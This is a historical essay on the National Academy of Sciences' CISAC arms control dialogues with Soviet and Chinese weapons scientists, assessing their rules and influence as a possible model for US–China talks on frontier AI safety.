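# The National Academy of Sciences' Arms Control Dialogues as a Model for US–China AI Talks

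## CISAC and its talks with the Soviet Academy of Sciences

The Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) is a standing committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scientists that advises the American government. The Academy founded it in 1980. In 1981, committee members began meeting privately with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences to discuss nuclear weapons and how to limit them, and they later opened similar talks with China and India. Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, also called CISAC, is a separate institution, though some people have belonged to both.

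The talks now attract interest as a possible model for unofficial US–China discussions of the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The two countries are rivals, the technology is dangerous and partly secret, and few people understand it well. American and Soviet physicists were in a roughly similar position in 1980. According to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*, which describes the current programme, the agendas can include topics too politically sensitive for formal government channels. The Chinese dialogue has already moved beyond nuclear arms to cyber security and crisis management.

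Diplomats classify these meetings by who takes part. Track I meetings are official talks between governments, Track 1.5 meetings include officials acting in a private capacity, and Track II meetings are between people who do not represent their governments. The National Academy of Sciences calls the CISAC dialogues Track II. The term fits the American side well enough but the Soviet side less well, since the Soviet participants worked for state institutes and some advised the country's leaders.

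### Where the committee came from

CISAC grew out of a rift between scientists and the White House. President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and its members pushed for a nuclear test ban. In the late 1960s, many scientists in that circle opposed Sentinel and then Safeguard, two missile defence plans, because they expected them to destabilise the arms race. *Controlled Exchanges* (Zuoyue Wang, 2019), a history of arms control discussions between American and Chinese scientists, recounts that President Nixon reacted by announcing that people in science should stay out of politics, and that in 1973 he dissolved PSAC along with nearly all of the presidential science advisory system.

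PSAC's former members kept their expertise and contacts, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, did the most to use them. He had met Soviet scientists in 1957 at the first of a long series of East–West scientific conferences, held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Harvard Gazette (2015) dates his lifelong friendships with several senior Soviet scientists to a visit to Moscow the following year. In Washington he led a handful of PSAC veterans who informally advised his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He also led private talks with Soviet scientists under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which is separate from the National Academy.

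These earlier talks deserve more credit than CISAC for the field's best-known success, the 1972 ABM Treaty, which was signed eight years before CISAC existed. The treaty limited US and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. It rested on the idea that if one side builds defences, the other builds more missiles to get through them, so a limit on missiles alone will not hold. Soviet leaders had at first wanted to limit only offensive weapons. Wang reports that Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who chaired CISAC for much of the 1980s, credited Doty's group with helping to change their minds.

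Doty's group shares the credit with others. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists approached their Soviet counterparts in 1964 with a proposal for a treaty limiting missile defences, and two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped to bring their government around. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group founded by Manhattan Project veterans, visited Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the same limits. Wang places the Doty group's discussions in the early 1970s, which would leave them little time to affect a treaty signed in 1972. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Paul Doty*, Doty founded the group in 1964, which fits Panofsky's claim much better.

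By 1980 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could no longer pay for Doty's meetings. He persuaded the National Academy of Sciences to take them over, and a private donor gave money. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who belonged to both groups, calls CISAC "a direct successor" to Doty's group.

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, a dissident physicist and foreign associate of the National Academy, to the closed city of Gorky. In February the Academy's Council suspended joint symposia, workshops and new projects with Soviet institutions for six months, and it kept the suspension in force until 1985. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the Council left individual visits to each scientist's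 conscience and exempted the planned arms control talks because it considered them of the highest importance. The suspension also weakened the Academy's links with the Soviet Academy. By the mid-1980s the Council had concluded that these links were too weak for it to press human rights cases with any hope of success, and this was part of the reason it resumed broad cooperation.

The National Academies now describe CISAC as having opened a channel when the two governments were not talking to each other about these issues. That is a fair description of its founding but less accurate for the later 1980s, when the governments were negotiating in Geneva and the scientists were often discussing proposals already under consideration there.

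### The working rules

Panofsky had seen one approach to such talks go wrong. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to let specialists settle the technical side of a nuclear test ban before diplomats negotiated the political side. The specialists agreed on a way to police a ban, but new test data soon exposed loopholes in it. In 1959 Panofsky led the American delegation to a further round in Geneva, on how to detect nuclear explosions in space. He concluded that separating scientific from political questions "was essentially a failure". Whenever the two delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists argued that verification would be easier than the Americans believed, and each side's view suited its own government.

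He thought the work in Geneva had some value, and that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty's ban on tests in outer space relied heavily on it. The problem was that scientists who served as delegates answered as representatives of their governments.

CISAC's rules look like a response to this, though Panofsky may not have derived them from it. In 1988 he described the committee's approach as "a problem solving rather than a negotiating or argumentative spirit". The participants had no agreement to sign, so they could admit a point without making a concession, and they discussed technical and political questions together. The National Academies today put more weight on the technical focus, which they say lets people argue on an objective basis in the common language of science. Geneva gives some reason to doubt this, because the delegates there split along national lines even over physics.

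The committee took no government money for its work. Panofsky said in 1988 that its budget came entirely from private foundations and accumulated general funds. (The Academy now lists both public and private sponsors.) Private funding gave the committee independence, and Panofsky felt free to criticise American nuclear doctrine in front of foreign weapons designers. It probably gave the committee continuity too. The ordinary exchange programme between the two academies depended on the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and when that agency's budget shrank, exchanges fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s.

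Although CISAC was independent, many of its members were insiders. Garwin had helped to turn the hydrogen bomb into a usable weapon. Michael May had designed warheads and directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. Lew Allen had worked on warheads at Los Alamos, then headed the National Security Agency and served as Air Force chief of staff. At least six of the members in 1988 had sat on PSAC. Others came from outside physics, among them the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the political scientist Alexander George. Members with this experience could judge technical claims on the spot, and officials in Washington could not easily dismiss them as amateurs. The committee's terms of reference were also cautious. It was to reduce the threat of nuclear war without reducing "the essential national security of this and other nations".

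Both sides agreed to issue no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. A short history that CISAC sent to European scientists in 1986, reprinted by the German physicist Klaus Gottstein in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (2011), says the purpose was to allow frank discussion. Participants can think aloud more easily when they don't have to worry about how a published text will read at home. The rule applied only to the talks, not to CISAC's other work. In 1984, CISAC taught arms control to more than 200 Academy members at a two-day tutorial, then turned the material into a book and sent it to members of Congress and the press.

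Although the talks were private, CISAC kept American officials fully informed of its plans and of what happened at the meetings. Otherwise, whatever the members learned would have stayed with them. The State Department seems to have valued the arrangement. In the autumn of 1985, the Deputy Secretary of State invited the committee to hold regular seminars for him and other senior officials, and they planned four for 1986.

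Panofsky distinguished CISAC's talks from Pugwash. Pugwash meetings were also private, in that organisers kept the press out and participants did not attribute remarks to one another afterwards. But Pugwash wanted to influence public opinion as well as advise governments, while CISAC gave up the public role so that it could keep its advisory one. Gottstein, who attended both kinds of meeting, argues that the two aims often exclude each other, because a body that encourages protest against a government's policies will struggle to advise that government.

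CISAC's format was hard to copy because it depended on a private academy that routinely advised its government, and few countries had one. From 1986 CISAC tried to persuade the academies of Western Europe to form a counterpart committee. The Max Planck Society in Germany replied that it had no mandate to advise its government, and the Royal Society in London was nearly as wary. Only the Italian academy, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, set up a standing committee modeled on CISAC. The effort resulted in a series of conferences, named after the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, which scientists attended as individuals.

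### The meetings with the Soviet group

The two groups first met in Moscow on 23 and 24 June 1981 and agreed on procedures and a broad agenda. They met seven more times by April 1986, once or twice a year, alternating between the two capitals and usually meeting for three or four days. The October 1983 meeting went ahead in Moscow about seven weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, at one of the lowest points in US–Soviet relations that decade. The groups had met twelve times by mid-1988 and more than thirty times by 2004.

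Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy, became chairman of the Soviet group in 1982. Nikolai Inozemtsev, who headed a leading Moscow institute on international relations, had brought him in. Velikhov later described the group to Metta Spencer in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*. Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, led the delegation by 1986, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst at the Institute of the USA and Canada, was another active member. Velikhov also recalled a general whose name he had forgotten. Velikhov's position was the most important because he could take arguments from the meetings directly to Soviet decision-makers. He advised the government on arms control before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and then became one of Gorbachev's science advisers.

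At the 1985 meeting in Moscow, the two groups discussed biological weapons, arms in space, what the ABM Treaty allowed, and the stability of the balance of long-range nuclear forces. The April 1986 meeting is much better documented, in a summary of who said what that the National Academy of Sciences (1986) marked "privileged". Its agenda ranged from halving the two nuclear arsenals to the balance of armies in Europe.

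The exchange on cruise missiles shows the format working. Inspectors cannot easily tell a nuclear-armed cruise missile from a conventional one. Panofsky asked whether the Soviet Union wanted to find a way to tell them apart or would rather ban both kinds. Kokoshin answered that he personally favoured banning both, even though each side would lose promising conventional weapons, because people could otherwise spend years on the verification problem. An earlier speaker had described the official position as a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones. If that meant the Soviet position, as seems likely, Kokoshin was going further than his government, which a Geneva delegate in 1959 could hardly have done.

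The discussion of chemical weapons went differently. The Soviet side thought verification would be easy and the Americans thought it would be hard, the same split Panofsky had met in 1959. A Soviet participant named Ustinov repeated Gorbachev's proposal of that January, called the problem ripe for solution and described the remaining verification questions as fine points. Doty replied that the two sides were like people crossing a stream on rocks, one step from the shore, and that the step looked short to the Soviets and long to the Americans. He asked how anyone would find stockpiles that a country had not declared. Spurgeon Keeny, a former arms negotiator, asked whether both countries might give up their protective equipment as a sign of good faith, and Lederberg suggested that an agreement that allowed for some cheating might, paradoxically, increase confidence. These were useful ideas,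 and the private rules had made national positions more flexible, but the two sides still disagreed.

### What the talks achieved

Panofsky said in 1988 that the committee could not be certain its advice had influenced government decisions. Velikhov made stronger claims, the clearest of which concerns anti-satellite weapons. He told Spencer that when the two groups met in Washington in March 1983, they settled on space weapons as one promising place to start. Garwin sent the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, ideas for a treaty. Velikhov went home and talked to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff, and in August Andropov announced a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration did not reciprocate, but Congress later cut off money for American tests.

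Other sources support part of Velikhov's account. He remembered the meeting as taking place a week before President Reagan's speech on missile defence on 23 March, and CISAC's list of meetings dates it to 16 to 18 March. A 1989 account in Physics Today also places his discussion with Garwin of an anti-satellite ban at a CISAC meeting. The claim that a conversation with a marshal led to Andropov's decision rests on Velikhov's recollection fourteen years later. His account is still the best evidence that the Soviet dialogue had a direct effect, because it identifies the people, the idea and how the idea reached Andropov.

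The claim is weaker for missile defence. Reagan's speech launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", and Soviet leaders had to choose between copying it and finding cheaper ways to counter it. They mostly chose the latter. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, Sagdeev writes that he and Velikhov had benefited from dialogues with senior American physicists, and he mentions CISAC in that connection. Garwin, for example, explained to Soviet colleagues where the American schemes were vulnerable. But Velikhov recalled that he had reviewed a Soviet plan for interceptors in space and helped to stop it in 1979, before CISAC existed. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, credits Soviet scientists with playing down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. The Americans probably strengthened an argument that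 their counterparts were already making. Similar caution applies to deep cuts in the arsenals, because Garwin had discussed reductions to 2,000 and then 1,000 warheads a side with Velikhov in Pugwash and Doty's group rather than in CISAC.

Several of the decade's most striking episodes took place outside CISAC. After Reagan's speech, Velikhov founded a public body, the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which wrote to American colleagues to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not and sent a delegation in November 1983. Velikhov said he needed a separate body because the American groups did not want to work with the official Soviet Academy. Von Hippel, who chaired the Federation at the time, writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) that CISAC's dialogue existed to advise the US government,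 while the Federation could be more freewheeling.

Freewheeling exchanges produced results that outsiders could see. In July 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan to show that foreigners could verify a testing halt on site. Gorbachev had allowed it over objections in the Politburo. Congressmen who had thought a test ban unverifiable changed their position, and in 1992 Congress enacted a testing moratorium, four years before President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In 1989 the same group and Velikhov organised a trial in which Soviet and American teams detected a nuclear warhead aboard a cruiser in the Black Sea. The trial drew on a technical study that von Hippel and Sagdeev had led.

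Velikhov told Spencer that most of these later projects went back to the CISAC meeting of March 1983. That seems to give CISAC too much credit, since he had already worked with American fusion scientists and argued about warheads with Garwin in the earlier talks. CISAC plausibly kept these people in regular contact during the years when little else did. The public projects also needed evidence that would persuade Congress, which CISAC's rules barred it from seeking.

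Historians disagree about how much any of these scientists mattered. Many observers give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War, but Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* follows networks of scientists and physicians from the Khrushchev years to the Yeltsin years and finds that they did affect Soviet policy. In a review of the book, Herbert Abrams (2001) explains that the networks got a hearing because of their members' standing. This supports the way CISAC chose its members, but it is not evidence of CISAC's own influence, because the groups Abrams singles out are Pugwash, the physicians' movement and an association of parliamentarians. The National Research Council's history praises CISAC's talks as a stable element of relations that complemented official negotiations. It cites the participants' expertise, the academies' persistence in finding money and the interest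 that governments showed. Those are signs of a healthy channel, but they don't show that the talks changed policy.

After the Cold War, the danger shifted to the weapons material that the Soviet Union had left behind. Velikhov listed eliminating plutonium and other fissile material among the subjects he associated with the 1983 meeting, and he thought the two sides had partly succeeded in doing so. CISAC later published a study of how to manage and dispose of such material, but this was advice from an American committee rather than a joint product of the dialogue. The American and Russian academies did work together on nuclear security, and in 2002 a joint committee urged both governments to gather highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium at fewer sites. However, the National Research Council explicitly separates that programme from the CISAC talks, so the programme's work cannot be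 counted as a result of those talks.

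## How the talks with Chinese weapons scientists were set up

CISAC had inherited its Soviet partners from Doty's group, but it had to find its own in China. Panofsky and the National Academy of Sciences first proposed arms control talks to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which seemed the natural counterpart. The Chinese academy replied that it was the wrong partner because it was a civilian body. Wang, whose archival study is the main source for what followed, describes a search that relied on trial and error and personal connections.

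### Panofsky's way in

Panofsky owed his standing in Beijing to particle physics. He had directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and the Chinese government made him its official adviser on the Beijing Electron–Positron Collider. He took the work seriously enough to go to Beijing three months after heart surgery. The Cultural Revolution had left Chinese science a decade or more behind, so his hosts valued his visits, and he used them to raise arms control. On his first trip, in 1976, he brought it up with the physicist Zhou Peiyuan at a banquet.

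T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist at Columbia University who shared the 1957 Nobel Prize, had recommended Panofsky for the collider post. More importantly, Lee had remained close friends with Zhu Guangya, the physicist who became the technical leader of China's bomb programme. In 1946 the Nationalist government had sent the two young men to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs, but American secrecy rules ended that plan. Lee stayed, while Zhu took a doctorate at Michigan and went home in 1950. By 1988 Zhu was a senior figure in COSTIND, the Commission on Science, Technology, and Industry for National Defense, and still helped to run the weapons complex.

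Zhu was at first suspicious of arms control. In 1963 he wrote a report for Premier Zhou Enlai that called the Limited Test Ban Treaty "a big scam" intended to keep China from getting the bomb. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the heads of the weapons programme and ended Chinese nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues saw that international politics could suddenly change their work, and they expected the United States to push next for a ban on all tests. Wang suggests that they wanted to talk to Americans partly to find out what to expect.

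That motive may also explain why China's nuclear missile force, the Second Artillery, stayed away. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), it kept out of foreign dialogues even though its work was no more sensitive than that of the weapons laboratories. Carnegie attributes the difference to the laboratories' greater expertise and experience in dealing with foreigners, but the laboratories also had more to lose from a test ban.

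### The meeting of 23 May 1988

Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, arranged with his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Guangzhao, for Panofsky to meet some Chinese scientists during a visit to a collider in May 1988. The Chinese academy could host a meeting even if it could not be the partner in the talks, and Zhou had worked on nuclear weapons himself. Panofsky arrived in Beijing without knowing whom he would meet. He saw the names on 18 May and called them "a somewhat frightening list" in his diary.

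Five days later he met with about 30 Chinese participants at the Institute of High Energy Physics. The only other American was Oren Schlein, an undergraduate at Nanjing University whom he had recruited to take notes. The Chinese side included Yu Min, the chief designer of the hydrogen bomb; Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of the nuclear tests; and Hu Side, from the institute that designed the warheads. Zhu was first on the list but did not attend. Wang thinks the lopsided numbers may have helped, because the hosts probably felt more at ease with one visitor they already respected.

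Panofsky argued that China had a stake in agreements it had not signed. The ABM Treaty, for example, limited missile defences, which let China's small arsenal continue to deter an attack. He also said that if the superpowers cut their long-range nuclear weapons by more than 75 percent, as China had urged, China would eventually have to join the process. He hoped its scientists would discuss this informally with CISAC.

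The Chinese participants first asked where CISAC's budget came from. They also asked what other channels existed between American and Soviet scientists, and whether CISAC's advice influenced government decisions. One participant said that no organisation in China could support this kind of work. Another said that if the Chinese took government money, they would not be speaking as independent scientists, and added, as Panofsky recorded it, "you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky answered that the Soviet side had no equivalent of the National Academy of Sciences either, and that informal talks were still worth having if each side could brief its government on them.

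Much of the discussion stayed general, but a Chinese participant said that China would prefer a quota on each nuclear state's tests to a ban on all tests or on large ones, because it needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable. The idea was new to Panofsky, and when he reported it to the American ambassador, Winston Lord, neither Lord nor his staff had heard of it.

He Zuoxiu, a theoretical physicist who had worked on the bomb, raised the possibility of a nuclear-armed Japan. Panofsky said he was suspicious of any country that wanted to reprocess nuclear fuel, because reprocessing is a step towards a weapon and makes little economic sense. He Zuoxiu was not persuaded, and later said that Panofsky also wanted to protect the market for American fuel.

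Zhou Guangzhao closed the meeting by calling for more discussions, either occasional or regular. He and Panofsky both knew that Zhou did not have the authority to decide this, and Panofsky guessed that Zhu did.

Lee had already been trying to reach Zhu. Wang's *李政道与中美科学家核军备控制交流* (2025) recounts this from the recollections of Zhu's assistant, Zou Yunhua. During the lunch break, Lee stood beside her while she telephoned to ask whether Zhu could come to the afternoon session. Zhu's secretary said he was too busy. Lee then asked her to tell Zhu that Lee was inviting him to a meal, and said Zhu would certainly come.

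Zhu had lunch with Lee, Lee's wife and Panofsky the next day. Panofsky worried that he was going over Zhou Guangzhao's head, but he made his case anyway. Zhu said there was some "political sensitivity" about setting up a Chinese committee and ended with "I will do my best." Lee followed up with a dinner at his Beijing home for Zhu and several Chinese disarmament specialists, and on 28 June he wrote to ask Zhu whether a meeting with CISAC could take place in October.

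These scientists also had American contacts outside CISAC. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Yu Min and four colleagues visited the laboratory in June 1988. Panofsky was therefore approaching a weapons establishment that had already begun to open up, which makes his success a little less surprising. Lee's part is harder to discount, because the two sides had not agreed to continue the talks until he brought Panofsky and Zhu together.

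### The first formal meeting

The American delegation spent 13 September 1988 preparing at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. State Department officials showed interest in the project and briefed the members on how China made security and arms control policy. Panofsky took Garwin, May and Allen to Beijing, along with the physicist Charles Townes, the political scientist John Steinbruner and CISAC's staff director, Lynn Rusten. On the eve of the talks, Lord warned Panofsky that the Chinese might be uncomfortable and fill the time with formal presentations. He advised Panofsky to chair the meeting to prevent this.

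The talks took place on 7 and 8 October in the hall of an association of Chinese who had studied in Europe and America, one of the few nominally non-governmental bodies in the country. This time the Chinese side had only six participants and an interpreter. Hu Side, He Zuoxiu, Zou Yunhua and the defence analyst Liu Huaqiu had all been at the May meeting. Du Xiangwan, Hu's deputy, and Huang Zuwei, a missile specialist, were new. The six were mostly younger than the bomb programme's leaders who had attended in May, and Wang thinks Zhu chose them because he wanted to make arms control a professional field in China.

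The agenda covered weapons in space, limits on nuclear testing, drastic US–Soviet arms reductions, the role of China and the other nuclear states in such reductions, and the effect of nuclear weapons on stability in Asia. May opened with a paper on space meant to start the conversation. Du and Huang replied with their own papers, in which they supported arms control in space even more warmly than May had but placed most of the burden on the superpowers. May answered that any agreement had to be verifiable and compatible with existing American policy. He noted afterwards that most American replies over the two days were similar, and that the Chinese were not yet ready to discuss their proposals in numbers. He was not surprised, because in his experience that usually took a few preliminary meetings.

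Lord's warning proved partly right. Panofsky wrote that the atmosphere was good, but "the main problem was to keep a discussion going" rather than dwell on the papers. He took the papers as a sign that the Chinese were serious.

Some exchanges were specific, however. Hu Side explained why he saw little value in a treaty that banned only tests above a certain size. A hydrogen bomb is set off by a smaller fission bomb, called the primary. Hu said the primary was the major problem for designers and usually yielded less than 10 kilotons, so a 10-kiloton limit would hardly constrain them. Even a 1-kiloton limit would leave room for experiments. He wanted the superpowers to cut their testing to one to three explosions a year instead. Because Hu was a weapons designer, the Americans learned a good deal from him about how his colleagues judged a test ban.

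In private conversations, the Americans also heard that China had softened its conditions for joining arms control negotiations. China's official position was that the superpowers must first make deep cuts and stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

Zhu missed the sessions again but sat next to Panofsky at the closing banquet. When Panofsky began to tell him what had happened in the talks, Zhu seemed uninterested in the details. At the end of the evening, Zhu said the discussions should continue, with a larger Chinese group that included some social scientists.

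### A private committee and a state delegation

The reason for Zhu's lack of interest became known only after his death in 2011. In a 2012 memorial essay, Hu Side recalled that Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, to open the dialogue. During the October meeting, Hu and his colleagues reported to Zhu every night, and Zhu suggested questions for them to ask and opinions to express.

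CISAC also reported to its government, but there is no sign that the State Department told CISAC's members what to say. Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine at the May meeting, while no Chinese speaker directly questioned any part of Chinese policy. Everyone in the later Chinese group worked for the government, and Zhu, unlike Panofsky, was responsible for an active weapons programme. Zhu also declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms control research.

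The American side was not wholly independent either. May worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory and Allen ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, both government-owned. In his paper on space, May made clear that he thought the ABM Treaty banned space-based missile defences, but he never named the Strategic Defense Initiative. Wang suspects that May's job made him careful.

The arrangement helped the Americans because what they said reached the head of the Chinese delegation's chain of command the same evening, which would have been unlikely with a group of independent professors. But they could not easily tell whether a Chinese participant was giving a personal opinion or one that Zhu had suggested. The Chinese participants could speak as individual specialists and learn what Washington might do next without committing their government to anything.

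CISAC's private status probably helped inside the Chinese system as well. In 1994 Yang Fujia, a physicist with close ties to the weapons programme, told Hecker that he could deal directly with the academy that designed the weapons if he came to China as a scientist, but would have to go through COSTIND if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of the two. Hecker learned that the academy's director could approve foreign scientific visits himself and needed permission from above only when foreign officials were involved. The rules may have been stricter in 1988, since Zhu had to go to the Central Military Commission even for a meeting with a private committee.

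### Tiananmen and the founding of the Chinese group

The next meeting was due to take place in the United States in 1989 or 1990. It was never held, most likely because the National Academy of Sciences halted its exchanges with China after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. In 1980 the Academy had exempted its planned arms control talks with the Soviets from a similar suspension. The talks with China were easier to let lapse because the two sides had met formally only once and the Chinese had no permanent body for them.

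Lee intervened again on 19 October 1989, when he wrote to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had once led the nuclear weapons programme and still had influence. Lee praised Panofsky's work on the collider, said that a visit from him would be valuable while the West was shunning China, and asked that Zhu take part in the disarmament talks as a formal member of the Chinese side. Wang's earlier study dated the letter to 1988 and treated it as part of the effort to start the dialogue. The 2025 article dates it to 1989, which makes it an attempt to rescue the talks. Panofsky does not seem to have made the trip that autumn, and nobody has shown that the letter changed anyone's mind.

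On 24 April 1990 the Chinese government formally approved continuing, irregular consultations between Chinese and American scientists through unofficial channels. That September Zhu held a meeting at COSTIND to expand the staff working on arms control. The Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control (CSGAC) was formed in 1991 as CISAC's counterpart, with Zhu as its first chairman. COSTIND sponsored it at first, and sponsorship later passed to the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, an ostensibly non-governmental body, but the members' employers did not change. The group's full Chinese name includes the association, and the 2025 article uses that name when describing the founding, so the civilian label may date from the start.

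The two groups met in Irvine, California, in October 1991. Zhu led the Chinese delegation on his first visit to the United States since 1950, and this time he took an active part. He had spent his career making nuclear weapons, but he told the meeting that "the military significance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated". The exchanges became regular with a meeting in Beijing in 1992.

### The dialogue today

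The dialogue has outlasted its founders. Song Jiashu, a former student of Zhu's, took over the CSGAC in 1994, Hu Side chaired it from 2000 to 2016, and Tian Dongfeng followed him. According to Hecker, the 1999 Cox Report on Chinese espionage ended the Chinese weapons academy's contacts with the American weapons laboratories, but the academy kept meeting CISAC through the CSGAC, and those meetings have continued for decades. He classifies them as Track 1.5.

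The National Academies list the dialogue as in progress, with two strands. One, with the Chinese nuclear weapons establishment, covers arms control, verification and delivery systems. The other involves military cyber institutes and covers cyber security and crisis management. The project's page for past events lists no meetings, and Hecker, writing in July 2026, gives no date for the latest one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the two groups now meet, or at what level. The lack of listed meetings and dates is weak evidence that the talks have stopped, since they have never produced public reports.

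Travel restrictions may have hindered the talks. At Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Hecker ran separate nuclear workshops with Chinese specialists. After 2013, severe limits on the Chinese participants' foreign travel largely confined those workshops to China. Hecker does not say whether the same limits affected the CSGAC.

Other unofficial channels are easier to follow. On 28 and 29 July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, held a Track II dialogue on nuclear security near Beijing with two Chinese organisations. According to NTI (2026), this dialogue has met several times since 2018, and strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which once sponsored Doty's talks with the Soviets, also argues for Track II talks with China. Its *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026)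 estimates that China has about 600 warheads and will have 1,000 by 2030.

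## What the Chinese talks achieved and how strong the evidence is

Panofsky and Garwin both believed that the talks with Chinese weapons scientists had changed Chinese policy. They knew the talks better than almost anyone, but they had also set them up, so they may have overestimated the effect. Even Wang, whose history is sympathetic to both men, finds the effect hard to judge. Some claims about the talks' influence are much better supported than others.

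### Changes of tone in 1988 and 1991

The earliest sign of movement came in October 1988, when Chinese participants privately told the Americans that Beijing had softened its terms for joining arms control. Beijing was probably already reconsidering, and the Chinese participants used a new channel to let Washington know. The Americans heard this on the last day of the first formal meeting, so that meeting can hardly have caused the change. Panofsky's visit in May might have, but that was only five months earlier, and Chinese speakers had defended the old terms to him then. The news was useful to the Americans, but it is not evidence that they had persuaded anyone. The softening did not lead to negotiations on numbers. According to Hecker, China still refuses three-way talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is so much smaller.

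Zhu's speech at Irvine in 1991 looks more like a change of mind. He said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. He also praised a CISAC report's argument that the nuclear powers should agree that the weapons serve only to deter others from using them, and should gradually pledge not to use them first. Zhu had evidently read CISAC's work, but China had promised for decades not to use nuclear weapons first, so he was welcoming an American move towards his own government's position. Wang also takes the speech from the biography *Our Father Zhu Guangya*, which is unlikely to be very critical of him.

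A paper that Zhu coauthored in 1992 is somewhat better evidence, because its argument was less convenient for a weapons builder. The argument was that a new weapon usually starts a new round of the arms race, that people glorify it at first, and that honest technical evaluation can show leaders that countermeasures will make it pointless. American scientists had long said the same about missile defence, so Zhu may have learned this from them, but he may instead have learned it from thirty years of building weapons.

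### Peaceful nuclear explosions

China long insisted on its right to peaceful nuclear explosions, meaning those for civil purposes such as excavation. This was an obstacle to a test ban because a peaceful device works the same way as a bomb, so a country can learn about weapons by setting one off. In the CISAC talks, Panofsky and his colleagues argued that such explosions were not worthwhile, citing American and Soviet failures. He Zuoxiu, the theoretical physicist who had also argued with Panofsky about reprocessing, resisted but later changed his mind, and China eventually gave up its claim. Panofsky believed that these discussions had probably helped persuade the Chinese government to drop its objection and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992.

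He Zuoxiu said in later interviews that Panofsky had not convinced him, and that he had recognised for himself that the explosions would cause unacceptable radioactive pollution. His denial casts doubt on what would otherwise be the strongest case for the dialogue, with a specific argument, a named opponent who changed his mind, and a change of policy. Neither man's account is conclusive. He Zuoxiu may have forgotten where he first heard the argument, as people often do, and he had little wish to credit Panofsky, whom he suspected of protecting the market for American nuclear fuel. Panofsky had just as much reason to remember a success. The two explanations may also both be partly true, because contamination was one of the things that had gone wrong in the American programme.

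Even if Panofsky did persuade He Zuoxiu, that may not have affected the decision. He Zuoxiu worked at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and nobody has shown that his opinion reached the officials who made the decision.

The dates also make it harder to credit the CISAC talks with China's decision to give up peaceful nuclear explosions. The NPT allows the recognised nuclear powers to carry them out, so China did not have to give them up when it joined in 1992. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids them, and Chinese negotiators in Geneva held out for an exemption until June 1996, when they accepted a clause that allows a later conference to reopen the question. Chinese scientists had by then heard the American case for years, which may have made the concession easier to accept. But the approaching end of the treaty negotiations explains its timing better than the CISAC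 talks do.

### The two treaties

Panofsky's claim about the NPT is therefore weak. By March 1992, when China joined, CISAC had held only two formal meetings with the Chinese, in 1988 and 1991. The United States had been drawing China into nonproliferation efforts by other means for much longer. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and Hecker recounts that American laboratories began training Chinese specialists that year in safeguards, the measurements and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Joining the treaty did not immediately change China's conduct. In 1994 it was still helping Iran and Pakistan, and some of its nuclear exports lacked safeguards.

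Garwin made a similar claim about the CTBT in a 2014 article, quoted by Wang, that listed China's signature among the important achievements of the talks. It is more plausible here that the talks influenced China's decision, because Hu Side and Du Xiangwan, who had taken part since 1988, held senior posts in the academy that designed China's warheads. A test ban would restrict that academy's work more than anyone's, and the government would have found it harder to sign over the two men's objections. In March 1994 Du told Hecker that he was certain China would sign, but only after a few more tests.

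China's weapons scientists had been preparing for a test ban since 1986, when they expected the United States to propose one and persuaded their government to speed up underground testing. When the proposal came in 1992, Zhu and others won approval for a second accelerated series. The tests were meant to perfect a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, and to make warheads smaller. On 29 July 1996, hours after the last explosion, China announced that it would stop testing.

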